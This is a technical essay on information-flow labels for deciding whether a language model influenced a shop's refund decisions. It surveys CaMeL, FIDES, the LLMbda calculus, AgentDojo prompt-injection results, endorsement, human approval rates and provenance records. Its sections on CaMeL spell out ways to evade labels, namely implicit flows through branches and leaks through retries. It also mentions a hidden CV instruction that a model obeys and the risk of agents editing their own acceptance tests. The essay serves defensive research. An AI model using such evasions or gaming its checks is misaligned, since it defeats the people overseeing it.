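A manager's number may go into a variable labelled model-derived, but a model's number may not go into one labelled model-free. The join of the two labels is model-derived, so the sum of a manager's number and a model's number is labelled model-derived.

Branches also need a label. Let pc (for "program counter") be the join of the labels of all the conditions that determine whether a line runs. The rule allows an assignment x := e only if

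label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ label(x).

The weekly job that defeated a simple taint tracker makes a good test. The shop wants the limit to be model-free, so it declares the labels in the comments:

```python
risk = ask_model(fraud_reports)    # risk: model-derived
limit = 200                        # limit: model-free
if risk == "high":
    limit = 100
save(limit)
```

The second line passes because 200 is a constant and no condition controls the line. On the fourth line, 100 is also a constant, but the condition above it reads `risk`, so pc is model-derived. Joining the constant's model-free label with pc gives model-derived, which may not flow to `limit`, so the checker rejects the program. It would reject the program even if the model had output "low" every week for a year, because it analyzes the program's text without running it. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information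 Flow* (1977), designed this check to be simple enough for most compilers of the time.

The checker would accept the job if the shop declared `limit` model-derived. But the gate's condition, `amount <= limit`, would then be model-derived too, as would any verdict the gate sets based on it. If the payment function accepts only model-free verdicts, the checker would reject the program at that function instead.

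A rejection, like a taint mark, does not prove influence. The checker would still reject the program if the fourth line set the limit to 200 again.

### Why the theorem holds

Denning's analysis originally had no proof that the programs it accepts satisfy noninterference. According to *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022), Volpano and colleagues proved this in 1996 for a type system that captures the same idea. The proof relies on two facts, which *Secure Information Flow Connections* (2020) calls simple security and confinement. Simple security means a model-free expression reads only model-free variables. Confinement means code in a branch whose condition is model-derived writes only to model-derived variables.

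Take a program that the checker has accepted and run it twice, with the same model-free inputs but different model outputs. The model-free variables start out equal in the two runs, and each kind of step keeps them equal:

1. If a line assigns to a model-free variable, simple security guarantees that the expression has the same value in both runs.
2. If a condition is model-free, both runs take the same branch.
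3. If a condition is model-derived, the runs may take different branches, but by confinement neither branch changes a model-free variable.

A loop repeats these steps, so if both runs finish, every model-free variable has the same final value in both. If the verdict is one of those variables, changing the model's output cannot change the verdict.

Tschantz and colleagues showed that an analyst who can only feed inputs to a closed system cannot certify noninterference. The proof avoids that limit because the checker has the source code.

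### What "termination-insensitive" leaves out

The condition "if both runs finish" makes the theorem termination-insensitive. The checker would accept this version of the gate, for example:

```python
while risk == "high":
    pass                   # do nothing, for ever
verdict = "approve"
```

The loop doesn't write to any variable, so it can't break the rule. But if the model outputs "high", the gate never returns a verdict, and a payment provider that treats no response as a refusal will refuse the refund. The theorem still holds because it applies only to pairs of runs that both finish.

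Timing causes the same problem in programs that always finish, because a slow verdict can also exceed the provider's time limit. Some stricter policies partly address this. Barthe describes a "constant-time" policy, developed to protect secrets in cryptographic code. It treats the branches a program takes and the memory addresses it uses as visible to an attacker. Applied to the gate, it would forbid any branch on `risk`.

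Shared resources are harder to label, because often no variable represents them. Suppose the weekly job and the gate share a disk, and a very long reply from the model fills it. The gate then fails when it tries to record a verdict. Neither program has a variable for free disk space, so this influence can't be tracked by labelling variables.

### Three systems for language-model agents

Researchers have recently applied information-flow control to AI agents, mainly to stop prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or a web page. Three of the resulting systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and plants hostile instructions in the data the agent reads.

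#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2025, divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for the task in a restricted form of Python. It never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program. The interpreter labels inputs by provenance and enforces policies at execution time (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

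The privileged model finishes writing the program before anyone opens the email, so the email's contents can't change the program. But the model must therefore write code to read a tool's output without having seen an example of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that agents performed reasonably only after every tool description included the exact format of the tool's output.

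CaMeL has no theorem like the one above, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found ways around its labels. The first works because CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. Rewritten for the weekly job, it looks like this:

```python
strict = True
limit = 200
if risk == "low":
    strict = False
if strict:
    limit = 100
```

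If the model returns "low", the job sets `strict` to False and labels it model-derived. It then skips the last line, so `limit` stays at 200 and keeps its model-free label. If the model returns "high", the job skips the fourth line, so `strict` stays True and model-free. The job then sets `limit` to 100 under a condition labelled model-free. The model's output determines whether the limit is 200 or 100, but the limit is labelled model-free in both cases. Denning's rule would reject the fourth line or, if the shop declared `strict` model-derived, the last line.

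Another gap is in the ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter, which requests a new program when a policy blocks one. Nothing labels the information that the block reveals. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can prompt enough attempts can extract all of it. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text causes the value to be treated as trusted.

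#### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last. FIDES gives the agent's whole conversation a label. If a tool returns data that would raise that label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model process its contents. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy might allow a payment only if no untrusted text has entered the conversation.

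The guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is weaker than noninterference. It requires that, along each path through a program considered separately, protected data do not affect the observable data. It does not cover what the choice of path reveals.

The refund gate satisfies the integrity version of explicit secrecy even though the limit determines which path runs. The test considers each path separately, and the gate always writes "approve" on one path and "refuse" on the other, whatever the limit is. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because noninterference would forbid almost any publicly visible tool call once an agent had read something secret. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but explicit secrecy cannot support the claim that no model influences the gate.

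FIDES was tested with GPT-4o against one of AgentDojo's strongest attacks. Excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged, the attack succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off, and never against FIDES with them on. With policies on and no attack, FIDES completed 41 to 59 percent of tasks, depending on the environment. The basic agent completed 70 to 99 percent without policies and 20 to 73 percent with them.

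#### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues also built a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, to supply the proof that CaMeL lacks. Every value in it carries a label. The conversation with the model has a label too, which is the join of the labels of all the messages sent. The model's reply gets the same label, and if the reply is code, it runs as if it were inside a branch with that label. A program can also clear a conversation or copy it temporarily, so untrusted text can be kept out of the main conversation without a fixed division into two models.

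The interpreter stops any run that tries to write to the conversation from inside a branch with a higher label. A similar check on variables would stop the job above at `strict = False`. The model's answer would then determine whether the job finishes, which a termination-insensitive theorem permits.

Language models' outputs are random, so the theorem has to compare probabilities instead of single results. Some runs may never finish, so the probabilities of the possible results can add up to less than 1. Garby and colleagues call two such lists of probabilities compatible if some third list is at least as large as both for every result and still adds up to at most 1. By the theorem, if two starting points differ only in data that an observer at some level can't see, the probabilities of the results at that level are compatible.

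Suppose a program outputs "approve" with probability 0.6 and "refuse" with probability 0.3 on one hidden input, and with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 on another. In both cases, a tenth of runs never finish. The list ω needs 0.6 for "approve" and 0.4 for "refuse", which adds up to 1, so the two lists are compatible, and the difference between them could come entirely from which runs fail to finish. If every run finished, the two lists would have to be identical. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 on one input and 0.5 and 0.5 on the other, for example, ω would need 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, and the theorem would rule the program out.

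To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running a program, which skips any computation as soon as its label rises above the observer's level and puts an empty value in its place. These shortened runs finish at least as often as the real ones, so their probabilities are at least as large. They also never use the hidden data, so they give the same list, ω, for both starting points. A computer has checked the whole proof in the language Lean, and the theorems describe the same interpreter that calls the model.

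To test whether the calculus is usable, Garby and colleagues used it to write an agent called Randori, which they ran on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each and three repetitions. They also reran CaMeL on two of the same models.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
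| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

CaMeL's attack counts include only the runs that finished. Turning on its policies roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. Randori always enforces its labels and did about as well as CaMeL without policies, partly because Randori's programs may relabel untrusted data as trusted. Both successful attacks used that permission. The task was to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file. When a program relabels data this way, the theorem still guarantees confidentiality but no longer guarantees integrity.

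The attack counts overstate how effective labels are. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that the agent's program would never contain, so the attack usually fails even without labels. With its policies off, CaMeL still blocked all but five attacks.

### Trusted does not mean model-free

These three systems treat data as trusted if no attacker could have tampered with it, and they treat the model itself as trusted. Costa and colleagues state this as an assumption. FIDES gives a reply the joined label of the conversation and the tool descriptions, so the reply to a trusted conversation is trusted. In the LLMbda calculus, the reply to an unlabelled prompt is also unlabelled, meaning trusted and public. CaMeL trusts the privileged model to write the program.

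Suppose the weekly job ran under FIDES. The manager's prompt and the shop's own fraud reports are both trusted, so when the model answers 100, FIDES labels the number trusted, and a policy that requires trusted limits allows it. The label correctly indicates that no attacker supplied the number, but it doesn't show whether a model did, which is what the shop wanted to know.

To answer that question, the system has to add a label at every call to a model:

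label(reply) = label(conversation) ⊔ model-derived.

In the LLMbda calculus, a program could mark a model's replies as model-derived by giving each prompt that label before sending it, since a reply inherits its prompt's label. The theorem holds for any lattice of labels, so adding this one requires no further proof.

However, the theorem compares two runs that use the same model and differ in their labelled inputs, while the shop is asking what would happen if the model itself answered differently. The proof should extend to that case, because the shortened runs would skip every labelled reply and so never consult the model, but Garby and colleagues do not state that version of the theorem. The refund gate avoids this problem because the model has answered before the gate starts, so the contents of limits.json are an ordinary labelled input, which the existing theorem covers.

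Under the new rule, everything an agent produces is model-derived. A model writes CaMeL's entire program, so every line runs under a model-derived label, and a payment tool that accepted only model-free calls would reject all of its calls. The tool would also reject every call from FIDES, because a model chooses each one. These rejections would be correct, since a model influences both agents, and they wouldn't indicate a fault in either system, since both were designed to keep attackers out.

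The new label is more useful for ordinary programs that handle some model output. Suppose a manager types both limits into limits.json, and a model adds a "reason" field that explains them to staff. FIDES can label each field of a tool's result separately, and a checker for the gate could do the same, labelling the limits model-free and the reason model-derived. The gate compares the amount with the limit and copies the reason to a log, which is also labelled model-derived. Every assignment follows the rule, so the wording of the reason cannot change any verdict the gate reaches. FLOWSH could not establish this, because it gives the whole command one label and would therefore mark the verdict as model-derived.

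Labelling the fields separately is safe only if the model's text cannot escape its own field. If the job built the file by pasting text together, a reason containing a quotation mark followed by `"standard": 100` could add a limit.

### Measuring which inputs mattered

Any word in a prompt may affect any word in the reply, so a strict system gives the reply the join of the labels on everything the model read. Two methods try to be less strict by estimating which inputs affected the reply.

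Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, start with the model's answer y to a prompt x, given a set of documents C. For a less restrictive label L′, they keep only the documents that L′ permits, written C|L′, and accept the label if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ,

where U measures how well the model predicts the original answer and λ is the loss they will tolerate. They then run the model again on the remaining documents and return the new answer with the label L′.

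The second run makes the method safe. If the estimate is wrong and an important document is dropped, the new answer may be worse, but its label is still correct because the model wrote it without that document. In a small test with Llama 2 models, the method found a better label in at least 17 of the 20 conversations where one was possible.

The method gives up full noninterference because the removed documents still affect whether the system returns a trusted answer. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add distracting text to keep the label from improving.

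Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure the flow in bits. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called an embedding. GIF, short for geometric information flow, estimates how much the model's next word would reveal about a small random change to the embedding of one passage. If τ is the size of the change, the estimate is

GIF(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM),

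where I is the identity matrix and the matrix M describes how strongly a change in each direction shifts the probabilities of the next word. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the model obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

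Štorek and colleagues proved, again in Lean, that the true flow is at most GIF(τ) plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The guarantee therefore covers only tiny changes around one prompt, not the replacement of one sentence by another. GIF applies only to language models, but the refund gate shows how a local measure can miss influence. When the limit is 200 and the request is 150, changing the limit to 199 or 201 has no effect, so a local measure would be zero, but lowering the limit to 100 would reverse the verdict. A system that uses GIF also needs a threshold below which it ignores a flow, whereas noninterference permits no flow at all.

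Both methods estimate which documents influenced a model's answer. The answer comes from a model whichever documents the methods discard, so neither method can make a limit model-free.

### What the proof assumes

A proof of noninterference for the refund gate would depend on three assumptions: every source has the right label, every path passes through the checks, and the code that enforces the rule is correct. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, also lists accurate labels and correct rules for propagating them among the things such systems depend on.

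CaMeL's retry loop can bypass the checks because the interpreter does not track what the loop does. The LLMbda calculus avoids that mistake but assumes that all data sources are part of the program. For example, Randori's bank is a simulation written in the same language. The theorem would not cover a real bank's software, which Garby and colleagues name as a limitation.

The gate is written in Python, and the rule is hard to enforce correctly in a language like that. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that programs can inspect and change themselves while running, and that errors can redirect them in ways that are hard to analyse. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and bounded loops, and the gate is short enough to rewrite in one. Compilers are a further risk because, as Barthe explains, they can preserve what a program computes and still break its security properties.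 Machine-checked proofs reduce these risks. Barthe's examples include seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of a form of noninterference that allows information to flow only through specified channels.

The remaining assumption is that the labels on the inputs are right, and no proof about the code can establish that. Suppose the manager types the limits by hand, and the gate reads each customer's tier from tiers.csv, a file that another team exports every night. The refund team labels both files model-free. At the gate's last line, the checker joins the labels of the amount, the limit and the tier, gets model-free, and accepts the program.

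But if the other team derives the tiers from a fraud model's scores, a change in a score can still turn an approval into a refusal. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the verdict stays the same when data labelled model-derived changes, and nobody gave the tiers that label. In the formula, the wrong label puts the tier in s, which the proof holds fixed, when it belongs in u, which the proof varies.

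One such file voids the conclusion, however carefully the shop has labelled the others. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label by default, which for the shop would be model-derived. With this default, if tiers.csv had been unlabelled, the checker would have rejected the gate until somebody found out where the tiers came from. The default doesn't help if someone has labelled the file model-free by mistake, because the checker can't test a label against the file's history.

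## Does checking or approving model output remove the model's influence?

Under the flow rule, labels only become more restrictive as data moves. If limits.json is model-derived, so are the refund gate's verdicts, the ledger that records the refunds and the monthly accounts that draw on the ledger. Within a year the label would cover most of the shop's financial records and no longer help anyone find where a model matters.

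Practical systems therefore let a program or a person deliberately raise the trust label of data. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) calls this endorsement, which it defines as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. For the shop, endorsement would mean examining limits.json and then relabelling it so that the gate may use it. The paper describes noninterference as too restrictive for most real systems, but warns that once a system permits such relabelling, "noninterference is lost".

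When Kim and colleagues had FLOWSH, the command shell that labels ordinary files, block every policy violation, with nobody to approve exceptions, the share of office tasks the agent completed fell from 88.2 to 58.8 percent.

If a user approves a blocked file change, however, FLOWSH makes the change but stores the restrictive label with the file, so approval is not quite endorsement. If the shop protects limits.json and the manager approves this week's version, the file still carries the label "model" and the proxy still blocks the payment. The manager could approve the network request instead, but that approval lasts for one command, so the manager would have to approve every refund. To approve the limits only once a week, the shop has to change the file's label.

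### Acceptable content and remaining choice

A check can establish that the contents of limits.json are acceptable, but the model may still have chosen them. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) gives an example in which a program may release information only if the time on a request is in the past. The requester supplies the time, so the program checks that it is in the past before endorsing it. The check excludes future times, but the requester still chooses which past time to send.

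Suppose the weekly job gains a validator that accepts only 50, 100, 200 or 500 as the limit for each of the two tiers, standard and gold. There are 4 × 4 = 16 such files. The model's choice among N accepted files carries at most log₂ N bits, which here is 4 bits a week. If the validator also requires the gold limit to be at least as high as the standard limit, 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 files remain.

| What the validator accepts | Files | Model's choice, in bits |
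|---|---|---|
| Any whole number from 0 to 1,000 for each tier | 1,002,001 | 19.9 |
| 50, 100, 200 or 500 for each tier | 16 | 4 |
| The same, with gold no lower than standard | 10 | 3.3 |
| One particular file | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the model has no influence on the limits, but the shop didn't need the model, because somebody had to know the right file to write the validator.

Even that zero depends on what happens after a rejection. If the job installs the one acceptable file anyway, the gate behaves the same whatever the model returns. If a rejection shuts the gate until somebody investigates, the model can still stop all refunds by returning nonsense, so its output selects between two outcomes, which is 1 bit. For the ten-file validator, keeping last week's file after a rejection adds nothing to the count, because that file is one of the ten.

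Researchers have already measured influence this way. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, call the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs "contamination". Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009) used logic solvers to calculate a program's channel capacity, a measure of how much control its inputs have over its outputs. Channel capacity is calculated for whichever input probabilities give the inputs the most control. An average over past weeks could be far lower, because it would omit files the model has never returned.

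Bits measure the number of alternatives, so a one-bit choice can still decide many requests. Choosing between a standard limit of 100 and one of 200 takes one bit, but it determines the verdict on every standard request above 100 and up to 200 for a week. For a single request, the model's influence is at most one bit, because the gate has only two verdicts. It is zero if every file the validator accepts would give the same verdict.

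The count also assumes that a person picked the four permitted amounts. If a model suggested them, that suggestion is also part of the model's influence.

Some theories of endorsement set conditions for when it is safe. Transparent endorsement, for example, lets a value gain trust only if whoever supplied it could already read it. That would stop a model from submitting, as the new limit, the contents of a file it has no permission to read. According to *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026), transparent endorsement preserves noninterference for secrets while allowing trust labels to rise. It therefore does not restore the property the shop wants.

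*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) defines acceptable influence by comparison with a reference system. If two runs with the same trusted inputs behave differently, the reference must be able to produce both behaviours, though it may read different untrusted content to do so. The shop's reference might be a clerk who can pick any of the ten files. A model that picks one of the ten then does only what the clerk could have done, but the standard limit may still be 100 because of the model's choice.

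### Restricted output types

FIDES, Microsoft's system for labelling an agent's data, applies the same principle to answers from an isolated model. The agent specifies in advance what form the answer must take, and the software prevents the model from generating anything else. Costa and colleagues add the answer's type to its label and order the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

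A yes-or-no answer (bool) carries at most 1 bit and a choice among three options at most about 1.6 bits, while free text has no fixed limit. A policy can therefore allow a consequential action to depend on an untrusted yes or no, but not on untrusted text. If the shop's agent asks whether a customer's email mentions a damaged item, a hostile email might change the answer, but it could not insert a different bank account number.

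Joining two labels of type bool gives bool again, so the type in the label does not show how many yes-or-no answers an action depends on. An action that depends on ten answers can have the same type label as an action that depends on one, although ten answers can distinguish 1,024 cases. A policy that relies on the bound should therefore also limit the number of questions.

Limiting a model's output to one bit does not remove its influence on the refund gate, because the choice between "approve" and "refuse" is only one bit. A model that decided every refund outright would satisfy the restriction. Restricted types work well against attackers who need to smuggle in instructions or addresses, but they cannot support a claim that no model influences a yes-or-no decision.

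### Automated checks on generated rules

Checks on model-written rules find real errors. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn written customer-service policies into rules for an AI agent's tool calls. Ordinary code then checked each candidate rule against the list of available tools and their inputs. It repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. Removing duplicates and candidates that appeared in too few of five attempts left 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the retailer.

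One retail candidate came from an instruction for the agent to authenticate the user first. Until the user was authenticated, it blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. In a separate batch, Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks and found that 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

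A rule can pass every check and still be wrong. From "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the model produced a rule that also refuses cabin upgrades on those flights, which the airline's policy permits. A hand-written set of reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not expose it. Another rule, for a telephone company, banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company should send them. It also passed the structural checks. Yu and colleagues caught it only by replaying recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

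Checks of this kind also cannot catch a rule that the model omitted. Under the retail rules, 40 violations still got through, and 21 of them broke two parts of the policy for which the compiler had produced no rule. One of those parts covers where a refund may be sent.

In the airline experiment, the choice of model also affected which rules were in force, even though the rules had to pass checks when the gate loaded them. A small model's version of the policy ended up as 10 rules and a larger model's as 14, and both sets passed. The agent completed a similar share of tasks under each set, so the difference may have changed few outcomes.

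AWS applies stronger mathematical checks to the Cedar rules that its language model generates. The software translates each rule into a logical formula to detect rules that allow everything or nothing. For example, a refund rule that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum allows nothing. The software also checks rules together. If one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids them under $500, the second overrides the first, so the first has no effect, which a reader could easily miss.

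A refund rule with a limit of $100 and one with a limit of $200 would both pass, because neither contains a logical error. Cedar's analysis can compare the two and report that the second permits more requests. This helps a manager reviewing a change see what the model's choice would do, but the manager still has to know which limit the shop wants.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, put the general limit plainly. They propose a "deterministic envelope", in which a model may work however it likes but its result takes effect only if it passes conditions fixed beforehand. If y is the result, π(y) the properties of it that matter to later steps, and C the conditions, then

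accept y if and only if π(y) satisfies C.

In their example, a coding agent adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment system. One run uses an unapproved library and fails. Two others pass with different code. Nobody specified whether account numbers with lowercase letters are valid, so one accepted version could allow them and another reject them. Mandl and colleagues concede that the envelope gives no assurance about properties that neither π nor C covers. They also acknowledge that C may admit several results and that another run may produce a different one.

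They don't let the agent edit the acceptance tests, because a model that can edit them can give itself more outputs to choose from. The shop should protect its validator in the same way.

### Human approval

A person can also endorse model output, as the commander does in Lincoln by signing the rule file. How much of the model's influence this removes depends on how often people reject the output, and why.

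Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts users for permission to run a command or change a file. Kim and colleagues cite a figure that users approve roughly 93 percent of these prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which attributes it to the company's usage data and adds that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the same rate. By August 2026 the rate had risen to 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

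A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects, but it is hard to explain such a low refusal rate by that alone.

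The manager who approves limits.json once a week is in a better position to check the model's output than someone clicking through dozens of commands. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are shown, against 3 percent of individual permission requests, which suggests that people do push back when they see a whole proposal. But although the manager can reject a file, the model still chooses what to propose, and a careful manager may approve any of several sensible files. Seeing the model's number first can also sway the manager's judgement.

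The manager could instead write down both limits before seeing the model's, and have the job use the manager's numbers whenever the two differ. Then the model cannot change the limits, as in the one-file case. But if the manager reconsiders a limit because the model's is different, the model is influencing the limits again.

Anthropic's automated reviewer is a classifier that blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, which made it a far better safeguard than the testers were. But it can't serve as evidence that no learned model influences an action, because it is a second model that decides which of the first model's commands run.

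### Proofs from an untrusted author

The case for endorsement is most convincing in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. If the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a proof of a false statement, an accepted theorem is true whether a mathematician or a model wrote the proof. A model could write the noninterference proof for the refund gate, and if the checker accepted it, the proof would be as reliable as one written by a person.

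By the strict definition, the model has some influence here, because it may fail to prove a true theorem and the shop may then decide not to release the gate. But the model cannot get a false theorem accepted.

Even a flawless proof that "the gate never approves a refund above 500" leaves the model's choice of limits untouched, because the statement is true of every file the validator accepts. If the model also writes the statement, it can pick one that is easy to prove and omits what the shop cares about.

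In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with EVIDENT, a system that tries to dismiss false alarms about memory errors in Android device drivers. A program called Frama-C/Eva can prove that an error is impossible, but a whole driver is too large for it to analyse precisely. EVIDENT therefore has a language model write a small test program, or harness, around the suspicious code, and Frama-C/Eva analyses that.

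In one real bug, the driver checks that a number is no greater than 16 and then uses it as a limit when writing to a list. A large negative number such as −(2³² − 17) passes the check but becomes 17 when the driver converts it to a smaller format, so the driver writes past the end of the list. A harness written by a model might include the reasonable assumption that the input lies between 0 and 16. The analyser would then correctly prove that the harness has no error, even though the driver still has one.

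EVIDENT reduces the risk by making the harness cover every value the input's format allows and by checking that it follows the path in the original warning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not prove that the harness preserves every bug. In tests with four language models, the system dismissed 78 to 102 of 160 false alarms, depending on the model, and none of 40 confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision instead, it dismissed 11 to 18 of those bugs, depending on the method. Leaving the verdict to the analyser helped, but the choice of model still affected how many false alarms a person had to read.

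A model's choice among valid proofs can also influence a decision if someone uses more than the fact that a proof exists. Suppose the shop asks for a proof that some pair of limits would have kept last year's refunds under budget. A model can prove this by naming any pair that works, which might include both (50, 200) and (100, 100). If the shop copies the pair from the proof into limits.json, the model has chosen the shop's limits.

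### When "checked" may replace "model-free"

The shop may say "checked" instead of "model-free" if its audience only needs the result to have a particular property. The property must come from a source other than the model, and the check must be sound for it. A theorem that a person stated in advance meets this standard. So does a key's position in a sorted list, because only one position can pass the database's check. With its validator in place, the shop can safely promise that no limit exceeds 500 and that gold customers never have a lower limit than standard ones.

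It may not make the substitution if several results would pass and the audience cares which one applies, or who chose it. For example, two files could both pass the validator, but a customer who asks for 150 would get the money under only one of them. It would therefore be false to call the limits model-free because they passed the validator.

The labels can keep the two claims apart. Instead of relabelling a validated file as model-free, the shop can add a label between the existing two:

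model-free ⊑ checked ⊑ model-derived.

The gate may then read checked files, and its verdicts carry the label "checked", so an auditor can see that a model had a part in them. The shop could also state in writing that a model proposes the limits each week, that a validator accepts any of ten files, and that the model's choice among them conveys at most 3.3 bits.

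## Can provenance records show that no model was involved?

If the shop states in writing whether a model proposes its refund limits, an auditor will want to know where this week's limits.json came from. A provenance record states which inputs, tools and people produced a file or other artefact. Such records can easily show that a model took part, but they can show that no model did only if they are complete, and few are.

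### The chain behind limits.json

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a vocabulary for provenance called PROV in 2013. In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. In a simplified form of PROV's notation, the record for the refund limits could be:

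```
used(model_call, fraud_reports)
wasAssociatedWith(model_call, language_model)
wasGeneratedBy(reply, model_call)
used(weekly_job, reply)
wasGeneratedBy(limits_json, weekly_job)
wasDerivedFrom(limits_json, reply)
```

An auditor would read these lines from the bottom up. The file derives from a reply and was written by the weekly job. The reply came from a call in which a language model read the fraud reports. The last line, which records the derivation, is needed because a job can read a reply and ignore it, so under PROV, use does not imply derivation.

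If the manager had typed the limits, the record might show only that an editing session generated the file and that the manager was responsible for the session. No model appears in that record, but it would look the same if the manager had copied both numbers from a chatbot and not mentioned it. PROV's formal version uses OWL, a language for describing data on the web, which treats a statement that nobody has made as unknown rather than false.

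### Observed and declared records

The absence of an entry from a record is stronger evidence if the record comes from observing the system. CamFlow, which Thomas Pasquier and colleagues presented in 2017, monitors a whole Linux machine from inside the operating system's kernel. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. CamFlow records these requests in a graph, which it can export in PROV's terms. FLOWSH, which stores labels with files, also monitors the kernel, but it reduces a command's history to one label, while CamFlow keeps the history.

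Suppose CamFlow is running while the manager edits limits.json. The graph shows that an editor read the old file, took input from the keyboard and wrote the new file, with no network traffic. The absence of traffic in the graph is evidence that there was none, because CamFlow would have recorded it. For the weekly job, the graph would show a connection to an outside address, but someone would still have to know that the address serves a model.

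This evidence covers only one machine from the moment recording starts, so it doesn't cover the manager's phone. A model stored on the same machine would appear in the graph as a program reading a large file, and an auditor would have to recognise the file as a model.

Most provenance records are declarations instead, in which a person or a tool reports what happened. For example, a line in Panayotov's settlement check names a risk committee as the approver of the tolerances. PROV can express both kinds of record. It can also attach a provenance record to a group of statements, so an auditor can find out who made them.

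### Signed build records

Software companies already sign provenance records for the packages they build, mainly to detect tampering. Two open standards, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), work together for this purpose.

An in-toto statement names an artefact, gives its cryptographic hash and contains a claim about it. The hash is a short value computed from the file's contents, and in practice nobody can make two different files with the same hash. SLSA specifies what the statement should include about a build. For the shop's refunds package, the statement would list the source repository and commit (a saved set of changes), the build settings, the service that ran the build and the dependencies it fetched.

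The build service, not the programmer, signs the statement. At level 3 of SLSA's build track, the service must keep the signing key away from the build steps that developers write, so that a malicious build script can't forge a record. A valid signature proves that someone with the service's key signed this statement about a file with this hash, and that nobody has changed the statement since. An auditor who trusts the service can conclude that the package came from that commit.

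An honest service may still leave something out. SLSA describes the completeness of the dependency list as "best effort", even at level 3. in-toto also offers a stricter check, a signed plan that lists the steps of a build, who may carry out each one, and which files may go in and come out. Files that match none of the plan's rules pass by default, but a final rule of `DISALLOW *` rejects them. But in-toto's recording tool hashes the files its user specifies and does not track which files a step opens, so an unreported input can still get past that rule.

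Version 1.2 of SLSA, released in November 2025, added a track for source code. At its highest level, two trusted people must agree to every change. The record then shows who approved a commit, but not who or what wrote it.

None of this currently applies to limits.json, because the weekly job rewrites the file without building a package. The shop could make the job sign a statement each week, but that would help only if the job's programmer made the statement mention the model's reply.

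### Rebuilding from source

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical package. Several people can then rebuild the refunds package and compare hashes, so the auditor no longer has to trust a single build service. If the service had added a model call to the package, the hash of its package would differ from the others.

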